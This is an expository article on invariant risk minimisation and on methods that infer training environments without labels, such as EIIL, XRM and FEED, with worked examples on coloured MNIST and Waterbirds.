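# Learning invariant features without environment labels: fixed and updated data partitions

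## Spurious features, environments and invariant risk minimisation

Invariant learning is a family of methods for training machine-learning models that keep working when the data change. These methods compare groups of training data, called environments, and push the model towards features whose relation to the label is the same in every group. Ordinary training instead uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the examples and minimises the average loss over them. A classifier trained this way often does well on new data from the same source but badly on data from elsewhere, because it depends on features that merely accompanied the label in the training set.

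*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so a network that labels green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel" makes few training errors but fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label changes in other environments. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered.

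Most methods for learning invariant features assume that the examples are already sorted into environments. Often they are not, and the algorithm must sort them. How well it can do this depends on the purpose of the sorting and on how much even a correct sorting can help.

### Two datasets with a built-in shortcut

Much of the research uses coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built in 2019 from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, flipped a random 25% of the labels, then coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the final label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The digit's shape matches the final label in 75% of images in all three environments.

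If we pool the two training environments in equal parts, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. Colour and shape are independent given the label, so their contributions to the log-odds of the prediction (its "logit") add. Colour contributes ±log(0.85/0.15) = ±1.735, and shape contributes ±log(0.75/0.25) = ±log 3 = ±1.099. Because colour's contribution is always larger, the best pooled predictor, which ERM should learn, always picks the class that colour indicates, and shape only adjusts its confidence. This is not a failure of optimisation, since colour is the better predictor on the training distribution, and more data of the same kind would only confirm that.

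The rule fails at test time. The ERM network of Arjovsky and colleagues reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment. The second figure is its out-of-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on data whose feature-label relations differ from those in training. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Label noise limits any model that ignores colour to 75% accuracy, and the same kind of network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0%.

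The other recurring dataset is Waterbirds, from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background. Bird type (the label) and background (the spurious attribute) together define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) trained by ERM had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, with the groups weighted by their training proportions. Its worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately, was 60.0%.

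Models fail on Waterbirds for a different reason than on coloured MNIST. The labels have no added noise, and the bird alone is in principle enough to determine the label. But a rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training images, and a large network can memorise the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues found perfect training accuracy on every group, including the 56 images of waterbirds on land, but poor accuracy on new images of that kind. Average accuracy hides the problem, since getting all 56 wrong would lower it by barely more than one percentage point.

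### Environments and partitions

An environment is a subset of the data, or the distribution behind it, in which some relations between features and label may differ from those elsewhere. A partition assigns each training example either to a single environment (a hard partition) or to several with probabilities, such as 70% for one and 30% for another. The researcher or the algorithm fixes a static partition before invariant training begins. With a dynamic partition, the algorithm re-estimates the assignments, or adds further partitions, while it trains the invariant features.

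A partition is "dynamic" if its assignments change during training, whether or not the data change over time. An algorithm can use a dynamic partition while training on the same 4,795 bird photographs throughout. Hospital records from ten successive years have a static partition if they are split once by year.

Not every partition is useful. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't show which correlations are stable. Shuffling data before training has the same effect. MNIST's raw data came from different writers working under different conditions, but its compilers carefully mixed the writers between the training and test sets, which removed the evidence about what was stable from one writer to the next. Splitting on an arbitrary variable does produce environments that differ, but it can also create new spurious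 correlations and destroy the invariance we want to find. If we split coloured MNIST by whether the digit's shape agrees with its label, shape would be right 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, and a method that discards unstable features would discard shape.

In a good partition, the spurious relation must vary across environments while the invariant one stays the same. Coloured MNIST meets both conditions by construction, but a partition made by an algorithm is not guaranteed to meet them.

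### The invariance condition and IRM

Write Φ(x) for the features that a model computes from an input x, and y for the label. The features are invariant across two environments e₁ and e₂ if

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

for every feature value h that occurs in both. In words: once we know the features, learning which environment the example came from should not change our expectation of the label. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, a paper on inferring environments where none are given, call this the environment invariance constraint. In coloured MNIST, colour violates it. A red image has label 1 with probability 0.8 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other. Shape satisfies it, with 0.75 in both.

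A small regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the same thing with a cause and an effect in place of shape and colour. Let the cause X₁ be a random quantity with variance σ², let Y be X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let the effect X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Regressing on X₂ alone gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. Regressing on both gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.909 in the first and 0.952 in the second, with the remaining weight on X₁. Only the regression on X₁ alone stays the same across environments and still works after an intervention on X₂. If a new environment fixes X₂ at a million, every predictor that gives X₂ any weight will have an enormous error.

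Invariant causal prediction, a method from 2016, had already used this link between causes and stable regressions. It searches for the subset of measured variables whose regression errors look the same in every environment. This suits variables such as income and age much better than pixels, since no pixel causes the label "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a version in which a network could learn the stable features itself.

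Their proposal is invariant risk minimisation (IRM): find features for which one classifier is optimal in every environment. Let Rₑ be the average loss (the "risk") in environment e, and let w be the classifier on top of the features. Then IRM is the problem

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every environment e.

The constraint expresses the invariance condition because, for the usual loss functions, the best classifier on given features outputs the expected label given those features. The sum of risks is needed because a network that maps every image to the same value would satisfy the constraint but be useless for predicting labels.

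This optimisation problem is hard to solve because it contains another one. To check whether a candidate Φ is allowed, one has to find the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty. The obvious penalty, the distance between w and each environment's own best classifier, is unsuitable for gradient-based training because it can be discontinuous. In the regression example, as the features' dependence on X₂ shrinks towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient on what remains, and the distance then jumps at exactly the point where the features become invariant.

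They measured the slope of the loss instead. If w is the best classifier in an environment, then nudging w leaves that environment's loss flat. A further problem was that one can shrink the features and enlarge the classifier, or the reverse, without changing any prediction, and thereby drive the penalty towards zero for nothing. So they fixed the classifier at the number 1 and let Φ output the prediction directly. The result is IRMv1, the practical form:

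minimise Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ · [slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1]² } over Φ.

The squared slope is the invariance penalty, and λ sets its weight. At λ = 0 the method is ERM. For each environment, the penalty is positive when raising or lowering the model's confidence on all examples would reduce the loss there.

### The penalty worked by hand

Coloured MNIST is simple enough to do this on paper. Take a predictor that looks only at colour and outputs the logit +a for red and −a for green. In an environment where colour agrees with the label in a fraction p of cases, multiplying the output by w gives the logistic loss

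R(w) = p · log(1 + e^(−wa)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^(wa)),

and its slope at w = 1 is a · (s(a) − p), where s(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) is the probability that corresponds to the logit a.

ERM, restricted to colour, matches the pooled rate of 85%, so s(a) = 0.85 and a = 1.735. The slope is then 1.735 × (0.85 − 0.80) = +0.087 in the 80% environment, where the predictor is overconfident, and 1.735 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087 in the 90% environment, where it is underconfident. The two slopes sum to zero, so ERM stops here. IRMv1 squares the slopes before adding them, which gives a penalty of 0.0150.

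A predictor that uses only shape, with a = log 3, has s(a) = 0.75, which equals p in both environments. Both slopes are therefore zero, and so is the penalty.

| Predictor | Slope, 80% env. | Slope, 90% env. | Risk, 80% env. | Risk, 90% env. | Risk at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only, logit 1.735 | +0.087 | −0.087 | 0.509 | 0.336 | 1.724 |
| Shape only, logit log 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

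λ has to be large because the colour predictor's risk, summed over the two training environments, is 0.279 lower than the shape predictor's, and its penalty is only 0.0150. So λ must exceed about 18.6 before the objective ranks shape above this colour predictor. In practice λ must be higher still, because the optimiser can also shrink a, which lowers the penalty at a small loss of accuracy.

The calculation also shows that IRMv1's information about which feature to drop comes entirely from how the examples are divided. If the same images are shuffled into two random halves, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in each. Both slopes are then zero for colour as well as for shape, so the penalty disappears and only the ordinary loss separates the two features, in favour of colour.

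IRM works on this dataset when the data are divided into the right environments. The IRM network of Arjovsky and colleagues had lower training accuracy than ERM (70.8% against 87.4%) but much higher test accuracy (66.9% against 17.1%). The 66.9% calls for some caution because Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRM settings partly by looking at performance in the test environment. Whether invariant methods beat ERM under fairer rules is a separate question.

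### Other objectives that use a partition

Risk extrapolation (REx), from Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, also needs environments and aims for equal loss in all of them. Its simpler form, V-REx, minimises the summed risk plus β times the variance of the risks across environments. In the table above, the colour predictor's risks differ by 0.173, while the shape predictor's are identical, so a large β favours shape. The variance for colour is 0.0075, which equals the squared slope from before. Another form, MM-REx, minimises the worst case over weighted sums of the risks. The weights add up to 1 but some may be negative, so the objective covers shifts more extreme than any mixture of the training environments. On coloured MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy with settings taken from the IRM experiment.

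REx requires equal loss across environments, whereas IRM requires the same classifier to be optimal in each, and both requirements have weaknesses. If labels are noisier in one environment than in another, even a perfectly invariant predictor has unequal risks, which REx penalises. Krueger and colleagues report that REx did poorly on regression tasks of this kind, while IRM did well. When they instead varied the mix of classes, digits or shades between the environments of coloured MNIST, V-REx beat IRM in all three cases.

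Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues studied on Waterbirds, minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss and has no invariance condition. This does not help on coloured MNIST with the two given environments, because the colour predictor's worst training risk in the table is 0.509, below the shape predictor's 0.562. Krueger and colleagues measured 22.3% test accuracy for this objective. Waterbirds has finer groups, which are the four combinations of bird and background. A background rule fails outright in two of them, so its worst-group loss is high.

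Even so, GroupDRO can fail when a network fits every training image, because the loss is then almost zero in every group and the worst-case objective has little left to improve. Under default settings, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from ERM's 60.0% to 76.9%, but on a dataset of celebrity faces both methods reached 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented a perfect fit on Waterbirds, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by stopping after one pass through the data. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% and 86.0% respectively, while ERM's fell to 21.3% and 6.7%. IRMv1's formula makes it vulnerable to the same problem. An example's contribution to the slope approaches zero as the model fits that example more confidently, so the invariance penalty is almost zero for a network that has memorised the training set.

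A partition that suits one objective may not suit another. The four Waterbirds groups, for example, would be useless as environments for IRM. Each contains only one kind of bird, so the best classifier within a group always predicts that group's label, whatever the features are.

### How many environments the theory requires

Even a correct partition needs enough environments for invariance in training to imply invariance everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues gave a first answer to how many are enough in 2019, for the linear case, where the observed data are a linear scrambling of stable and unstable variables. If the data have d dimensions and the learned representation has rank r (roughly, it keeps r independent directions), about d − r + d/r environments are enough, provided none is redundant. With d = 100 and r = 10, that makes 100 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues called the result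 pessimistic and noted that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They had no corresponding result for non-linear features.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a more precise answer for classification on how many environments IRM needs, and shows what happens with fewer. In its model, each example has some invariant features, distributed around a mean that depends only on the label, and dₑ environmental features, whose means depend on both the label and the environment. In the linear case, if the number of environments E is greater than dₑ, the IRM solution uses only the invariant features, barring degenerate cases. If E ≤ dₑ, there is a predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint, uses environmental features and has lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM will select it.

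A toy case with two environments and two environmental features, each with unit noise, shows how this happens. The features average 2 and 1 times the label in one environment, and 1 and 2 times the label in the other. Each feature's strength changes between the environments, so IRM rejects either feature alone. Their sum averages 3 times the label in both, with the same noise, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both environments and satisfies the constraint. But the sum is as spurious as its parts, and the classifier will fail in an environment where both features reverse sign. A third training environment in which both features average 1 times the label rules out this solution, because no weighting of the two features is equally informative in all three. Each further non-redundant environment removes one such accidental combination.

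Many algorithms that create their own partitions create two environments, which by this count can deal with one spurious dimension. Coloured MNIST has only one, colour, so it is an unusually favourable test. Photographs presumably have many more. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect realistic data to have far more environmental dimensions than environments, and they show that a predictor using only environmental features can then sometimes outperform the invariant one on the training environments.

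Their non-linear result is bleaker. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features inside a ball around each training environment's mean, and all the features outside these balls, as ERM would. Each ball is large enough to hold nearly all of its environment's data, and the share of training data outside the balls shrinks exponentially with the number of environmental dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and a moderate radius (ε = 1.5 in their theorem), the bound on this share is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so no realistic sample would contain such a point, and the invariance penalty is negligible. Yet in a test environment whose mean lies well away from the training means, nearly all the data fall outside the balls and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than about 97% of the time.

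The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that the IRM objective cannot reliably distinguish it from a truly invariant one. It does not show that gradient descent on an actual network would find it, and the network trained on coloured MNIST evidently found a better solution. The construction also relies on training environments that barely overlap. Still, the theorem shows that in the non-linear case a few well-chosen environments are not enough to guarantee invariance. Test environments have to resemble the training ones, and where they do, ERM may already be good enough.

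### Where IRMv1 departs from invariance

IRMv1 has a further limitation beyond those of IRM itself, because it lets the classifier adjust only an overall multiplier. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) left open whether a non-invariant predictor could satisfy both terms of their objective. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) answered this question in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, using a simplified coloured MNIST whose input is just two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Each bit disagrees with the label with some probability, called its flip rate.

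With the original flip rates, 0.25 for shape and 0.2 and 0.1 for colour in the two environments, the single-multiplier version of IRM finds the shape predictor, as intended. When shape is the more reliable signal, with a flip rate of 0.1 against 0.2 and 0.25 for colour, the method chooses a predictor that relies on colour more than ERM does, even though one would expect this case to be easier. In a test environment where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, its squared-error loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant predictor.

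A hand calculation shows how this predictor avoids the penalty. Labels are +1 or −1. The predictor outputs 0.956 when shape and colour both point to +1, and 0.294 when shape points to +1 and colour to −1. In the environment with colour rate 0.2, the true average labels in those two situations are 0.946 and 0.385, so the first output is slightly too high and the second is clearly too low. The two errors cancel when weighted by how often each occurs and how large the output is, so rescaling both outputs together would not reduce the loss. In the other environment the true averages are 0.929 and 0.5, and the errors cancel again. The slope is therefore zero in both environments. The invariance condition still fails, because a classifier free to adjust the two outputs separately would adjust them differently in each environment. This predictor also has lower training loss than the invariant one,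 so the method selects it instead.

Kamath and colleagues show that the method makes the same choice with any number of environments, as long as colour's flip rate stays below 0.28 in all of them. The same kind of failure occurs for every shape flip rate below about 0.146. The effect was milder with real networks on coloured MNIST images, where IRMv1 did about as well as ERM at test under the altered rates and clearly better under the original ones. So IRMv1's success on the standard benchmark is partly due to the flip rates the benchmark's designers chose.

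*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) tried to fix this by reversing the condition, so that training holds fixed the model's average output for a given label instead of the average label for a given output. On one version of coloured MNIST, the new method reduced test risk to 0.29, close to an oracle's 0.24. IRMv1 got 0.47 under one optimisation scheme and 0.69 under the other. A model that gives both labels equal probability for every image has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and IRMv1's training risk in that second run was also 0.69, so it had learned nothing. On another version the gain was much smaller, 0.64 against 0.69.

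Exact IRM, without the single-multiplier shortcut, can also choose a poor predictor when more than one is invariant. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a lower loss than the first in all the training environments but a higher loss in some unseen ones. IRM chooses the second because it can compare them only by training loss.

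All the calculations above use exact rates, but rates estimated from real data have sampling error. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments with a shape flip rate of 0.25 throughout, for which the single-multiplier method finds the invariant predictor, and changed the shape rates slightly, to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, with similarly small changes to the colour rates. If the penalty is strict, no useful predictor satisfies it in all three of the changed environments, and the method predicts zero for everything. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but nobody had a principled way of choosing λ. Changes of this size could be expected from finite samples even with every example in its correct environment, and an algorithm that has to guess the environments will add assignment errors.

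## Inferring one fixed partition from a biased model

If nobody has recorded which environment each example came from, an ordinary model's mistakes can help sort the examples into environments. An ERM network trained on Waterbirds relies heavily on the background, so the new photographs it misclassifies are mostly those in which the background doesn't match the bird. If we could group such photographs from the training set into one environment, an invariant learner would have evidence that the background is unreliable.

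Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL; Creager et al., 2021) uses this idea to build a fixed partition. It needs a reference model, a model whose errors or features are used to partition the data. The reference model should depend on the spurious feature as much as possible, even though this makes it a bad classifier.

### EIIL step by step

1. Train the reference model by ERM on all the data, ignoring any environments.
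2. Freeze it and store its output (the logit) for every training example.
3. Give each example a probability of belonging to environment 1, starting from random values. Adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent until the invariance penalty of the frozen model is as large as possible.
4. Freeze the probabilities and use them to draw a hard assignment for each example.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the two environments, with IRM, GroupDRO or another objective that uses a partition.

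Step 3 is IRMv1 in reverse. IRMv1 holds the partition fixed and looks for a model with a small penalty, whereas EIIL holds the model fixed and looks for a partition with a large one. In symbols, it maximises

Σₑ | (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · gᵢ | over q,

where N is the number of examples, qᵢ(e) is the probability that example i belongs to environment e, and gᵢ is the slope of example i's loss with respect to the multiplier w at w = 1. The average loss plays no part in this search.

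The search adjusts a separate probability for each example, 50,000 in total on coloured MNIST. It still takes little compute on large networks because it uses only the stored logits. On Waterbirds, 20,000 search steps and a briefly trained reference model added 0.4% to the training time. Creager and colleagues also tried updating the partition and the new model in turn, but saw no benefit.

### What the search finds

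With two classes and a single logit, the best partition can be worked out by hand. The slope gᵢ is negative when the reference model classifies an example correctly, because more confidence would lower the loss, and positive when the model is wrong. Slopes of opposite sign cancel within an environment, so the objective is largest when all the negative slopes are in one environment and all the positive ones are in the other. The best partition therefore separates the reference model's correct predictions from its errors.

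On coloured MNIST, the best pooled predictor always picks the class that colour indicates, so its errors are the 15% of images whose colour disagrees with the label. Separating its errors from its correct predictions therefore splits the data by colour agreement. The colour-only predictor from before has logit 1.735 and s(a) = 0.85. Its slope is 1.735 × (0.85 − 1) = −0.26 where colour always agrees with the label and 1.735 × (0.85 − 0) = +1.47 where it never agrees, compared with slopes of ±0.087 in the supplied environments.

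| Partition of coloured MNIST | Colour predictor's slopes | Its penalty | Shape predictor's slopes | Its penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied (80% and 90%) | +0.087, −0.087 | 0.015 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Colour agrees / disagrees with label | −0.26, +1.47 | 2.24 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Shape agrees / disagrees with label | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.27, +0.82 | 0.75 |
| Red images / green images | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

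Splitting by colour agreement makes the colour predictor's penalty about 150 times larger. The shape predictor's penalty stays at zero because each image's colour depends only on its label, so shape is right 75% of the time whether or not the colour agrees. The third row shows the partition that the same search would produce from a reference model that relies on shape. With that partition, the shape predictor is penalised instead, and an invariant learner would keep colour.

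Creager and colleagues state the general result as Proposition 1. Suppose the data have a spurious feature z and a valuable feature v, and the reference model outputs only z. Then the partition that most violates the invariance condition puts the examples with y = z in one environment and those with y ≠ z in the other. They measure the violation by the sufficiency gap, which is the absolute difference between the two environments' average labels among examples with the same model output, averaged over the data.

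The proof uses labels 0 and 1. Every example with z = 1 has label 1 in the first environment and label 0 in the second, and the reverse holds for z = 0. The difference between environments is therefore 1 for both values of z, which is the maximum. In the supplied environments, the difference is only 0.1, between 0.8 and 0.9. The converse also holds. If the environments are split by whether y and z agree, a model that uses only z violates the condition most.

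The proposition guarantees a large violation, which helps only if the reference model has learned the wrong feature. If the reference model mixes z and v, the violation may not be maximal, but EIIL may still find a useful partition.

A shortcut replaces the gradient search by sorting the examples into bins by the reference model's output, then separating the two labels within each bin. This makes the gap as large as possible in every bin, but it does not determine which label goes to which environment. On coloured MNIST, combining label 1 from the red bin with label 0 from the green bin gives the split by colour agreement. Combining label 1 from both bins gives environments with a single label each, which are useless for IRM. Creager and colleagues' binned version in effect separated errors from correct predictions and reached 69.0% test accuracy, about the same as the full search.

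### Accuracy, and how much the penalty contributes

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on four datasets in 2021. The coloured MNIST and Adult-Confounded figures are accuracy on the shifted test data, and the other two are worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL | With supplied environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (GroupDRO) |
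| CivilComments | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (GroupDRO) |
| Adult-Confounded | 31.1% | 78.8% | not tested |

On coloured MNIST, EIIL did 2.9 points better than IRM with the supplied environments, which fits the stronger signal in the calculation. This difference is about as large as the standard deviations over ten runs (2.7 and 2.3), so it is much less certain than the gain over ERM. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) also found that inferred environments can improve on the supplied ones on this dataset.

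On Waterbirds, EIIL inferred the environments and GroupDRO used them to train the final model. EIIL put most of the photographs whose background didn't match the bird in the same environment. Average accuracy was 96.9%, close to ERM's 97.3%.

The improvement on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments, is weaker evidence than it looks because it did not come from discovering a spurious feature. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model by the final model's worst-group accuracy on validation data, and this led them to a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same answer. Its errors are all the comments with the other label, so it partitioned the data by label.

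Adult-Confounded helps show where EIIL's gains come from. It is a resampled set of US census records in which the task is to predict whether income exceeds $50,000. In training, 94% of the people in two of the four race-and-sex subgroups have the high-income label, against 6% in the other two, and these rates are reversed at test. EIIL both adds the invariance penalty and changes how much each example counts. Because the loss is averaged within each environment before it is summed, an example in a small environment has more weight. In a separate set of runs, full EIIL reached 79.8% accuracy. The same partition without the penalty still gave 69.2%, while a random partition with the penalty gave 17.6%.

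The weighting matters on coloured MNIST too. If we split the images into environments exactly by whether their colour agrees with their label, the 15% with misleading colours have the same total weight as the other 85%, so colour carries no information about the label. The colour predictor's summed risk is 2.06 and the shape predictor's is 1.12, so the objective is lower for the shape predictor even at λ = 0. With the supplied environments, λ had to exceed 18.6 for this to hold. A good enough partition therefore makes the objective much less dependent on the penalty.

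### When the reference model learns the right feature

Everything so far depends on a reference model that uses the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the share of flipped labels in coloured MNIST, which determines how reliably shape predicts the label. Colour predicts the wrong label for 15% of the pooled training images, so the ideal ERM predictor follows colour when more than 15% of the labels are flipped and shape when fewer are.

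The measured change was more gradual. With more than 20% of labels flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM with supplied environments. Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed, because the reference model had learned shape. When Creager and colleagues used a hand-coded colour classifier as the reference model instead, EIIL did well at every noise level, which confirms that the original reference model caused the failure.

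*Decorr* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a different way to partition data, reports a similar failure with 10% of labels flipped. EIIL's test error was 77%, compared with 43% for ERM and 40% for IRM on a random partition. Colour disagreed with the label for 30% of the images in one of EIIL's environments and 14% in the other. The rate over all the training images is 15%, so the first environment must have held only about 6% of them. Colour matched the label for most of the images in that environment, so the reference model presumably misclassified those images because of their shape.

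So EIIL can seriously hurt performance on data where ERM would have been fine, and we can't tell from the training data which case we are in. Creager and colleagues suggest using EIIL only with a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply on validation data that resemble the expected shift. This requires some shifted data with labels, though not environment labels.

A large reference model can also fail by memorising the Waterbirds training set, because it then makes no errors to separate and its slopes gᵢ are all close to zero. Creager and colleagues got their 78.7% with a reference model trained for a single pass through the data, and longer training gave worse results. They attribute this to the network learning the background early and the harder cases later.

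Choosing when to stop is therefore crucial, and it is hard to do without knowing the groups. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) object that methods of this kind make this choice using validation data with human group labels, which the methods are supposed to do without. They report that EIIL's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 78.7% with such labels and 64.5% without them, slightly below the 66.4% they report for ERM.

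### Other ways to get a biased reference model

Several methods share EIIL's basic plan and differ mainly in how they keep the reference model dependent on the spurious feature.

Just train twice (JTT), from 2021, has the simplest rule. As Creager and colleagues describe it, JTT trains an ERM model, puts the examples it misclassifies in one group and the rest in another, and then trains a second model with more weight on the misclassified examples. The groups can be identical to EIIL's, but the second model has no invariance penalty. JTT assumes that after a limited number of epochs the errors are mostly examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong label, so it has the same problem of when to stop training the first model. In the comparison by Pezeshki and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 86.7% with group labels for validation to 71.2% without them.

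FEED (2024) changes the loss instead. It trains the reference model with generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient is that of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by p^q. At q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. Whatever the model learns first therefore dominates the rest of its training.

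FEED also keeps the hard examples away from the reference model. It splits the data into two random halves and trains the reference model on one. After each epoch, it moves the examples that fit the model's current rule into that half and the others out of it. The assignments change while the reference model trains but are fixed before invariant training begins, so the partition is still static. FEED relies on the spurious feature being easier to learn than the invariant one, even if it is less predictive. On coloured MNIST with 10% of labels flipped, where EIIL fails, FEED still separated the images by whether their colour agreed with the label.

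Amplifying the bias can go too far. Creager and colleagues tested an earlier method from 2020, learning from failure, which uses the same loss to weight examples for a second model trained alongside the first. At q = 0.7 it scored 90.0% on the coloured MNIST test set, well above the 75% that a model relying on shape alone can reach, but only 15.0% on the training set. The second model had learned to predict the opposite of what colour indicates, which happens to give high accuracy on this test set.

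Pezeshki and colleagues' cross-risk minimisation (XRM) deals with memorisation by using a model's predictions on examples it was not trained on. It splits the training set into two random halves and trains one of two "twin" networks on each. Every training example is then new to one of the twins, so that twin can't have memorised it.

Splitting the data by an ordinary network's held-out errors would leave about half of the Waterbirds minority group among the majority, because the network classifies about half of those images correctly. XRM therefore makes the twins misclassify more of the group by training each on the other's confident mistakes, which increases their dependence on the easy feature. At each training step, if a twin misclassifies a held-out example, XRM may replace that example's label with the wrong prediction, and the other twin then trains on the false label. If there are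 two classes and the twin assigns probability p to its wrong prediction, the replacement happens with probability 2p − 1, which is 0 at p = 0.5 and 0.9 at p = 0.95.

After training, XRM puts an example in the "mistake" environment if either twin's prediction differs from the original label. The same rule can split the validation data, so GroupDRO or another method can tune its settings on inferred groups. For the twins themselves, XRM chooses the settings that replace the most labels. Pezeshki and colleagues found that on Waterbirds this count closely tracks the final worst-group accuracy. They also found that XRM needs both the held-out halves and the label replacement.

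XRM needs no group labels, but it still assumes that the easily learned feature is the spurious one. A confident mistake on a held-out image shows only that the image contradicts an easily learned rule, and that rule may not be spurious. XRM's developers acknowledge that it picks the wrong environments when the easily learned feature is the invariant one.

### Partitions built from features

Some methods use a network's features instead of its errors. *Coping with Change* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies IRM to photographs of closely related species, which do not come divided into environments. It clusters the last-layer features of a ResNet-50 with soft k-means, which finds k cluster centres and gives each image a probability of belonging to each cluster. The clusters then serve as environments. This assumes that images with similar features come from similar conditions, and that the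 spurious relation differs between clusters.

The second assumption can fail even when the clusters capture the spurious feature perfectly. Suppose clustering separates coloured MNIST into red and green images, as in the last row of the table of slopes. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both clusters, so the relation between colour and label doesn't vary between them, and the colour predictor's penalty is zero.

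Le, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments*, avoid this problem by using the labels within each cluster. They grouped the features of an ERM model on coloured MNIST into eight clusters and found that these were 99.99% pure in colour but only 85% pure in class. In a red cluster, colour is misleading for the examples of the rarer class. The method collects the rarer class from every cluster into one environment. A second contains the same examples plus an equal number from the majority classes. The two environments overlap and leave out about 70% of the data, so strictly they are not a partition.

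IRM on these environments reached 68.0%, about the same as EIIL. ERM on the balanced environment alone reached 65.7%, so here too most of the gain comes from rebalancing. IRM does not seem to have merely learned the reversed colour rule, even though one environment consists entirely of misleading colours. Its accuracy stayed largely constant when Le and colleagues varied the share of misleading colours in the test data from 10% to 90%. The method works without a badly trained reference model, but it needs features that cluster more tightly by the spurious attribute than by class. Le and colleagues showed such clustering only for coloured MNIST, where the attribute is unusually simple.

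Liao and colleagues argue against any use of labels in partitioning noisy data. Two people with identical records may have different incomes by chance, and a rule that uses labels can put them in different environments for that reason alone. The relation between input and label then differs between the environments only because of how the data were split.

Their method, Decorr, uses only the inputs. It searches for a subset of the data in which the features are as uncorrelated with one another as possible, makes this subset an environment, and repeats the search on the remaining data. To find each subset, it gives each example a weight between 0.1 and 1 and minimises the squared distance between the weighted correlation matrix and the identity matrix, with a term that controls the subset's size. It then selects each example with probability equal to its weight. The assumption is that spurious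 features are harmful because of their correlation with the invariant ones, so an environment without this correlation makes it possible to tell the two apart.

In theory, however, a partition based on inputs alone does not stop IRM from using spurious features. Let f(x) = E[y | x] be the ideal ERM predictor. If the environment depends only on x, it gives no further information about the label once x is known, so E[y | f(x) = h, e] = h in every environment. The ideal ERM predictor therefore satisfies the invariance condition, and no other predictor has lower risk, so IRM will select it along with any spurious features it uses. Such a partition can help only when real models fall short of this ideal, for instance because they are too simple for the data or have too few examples.

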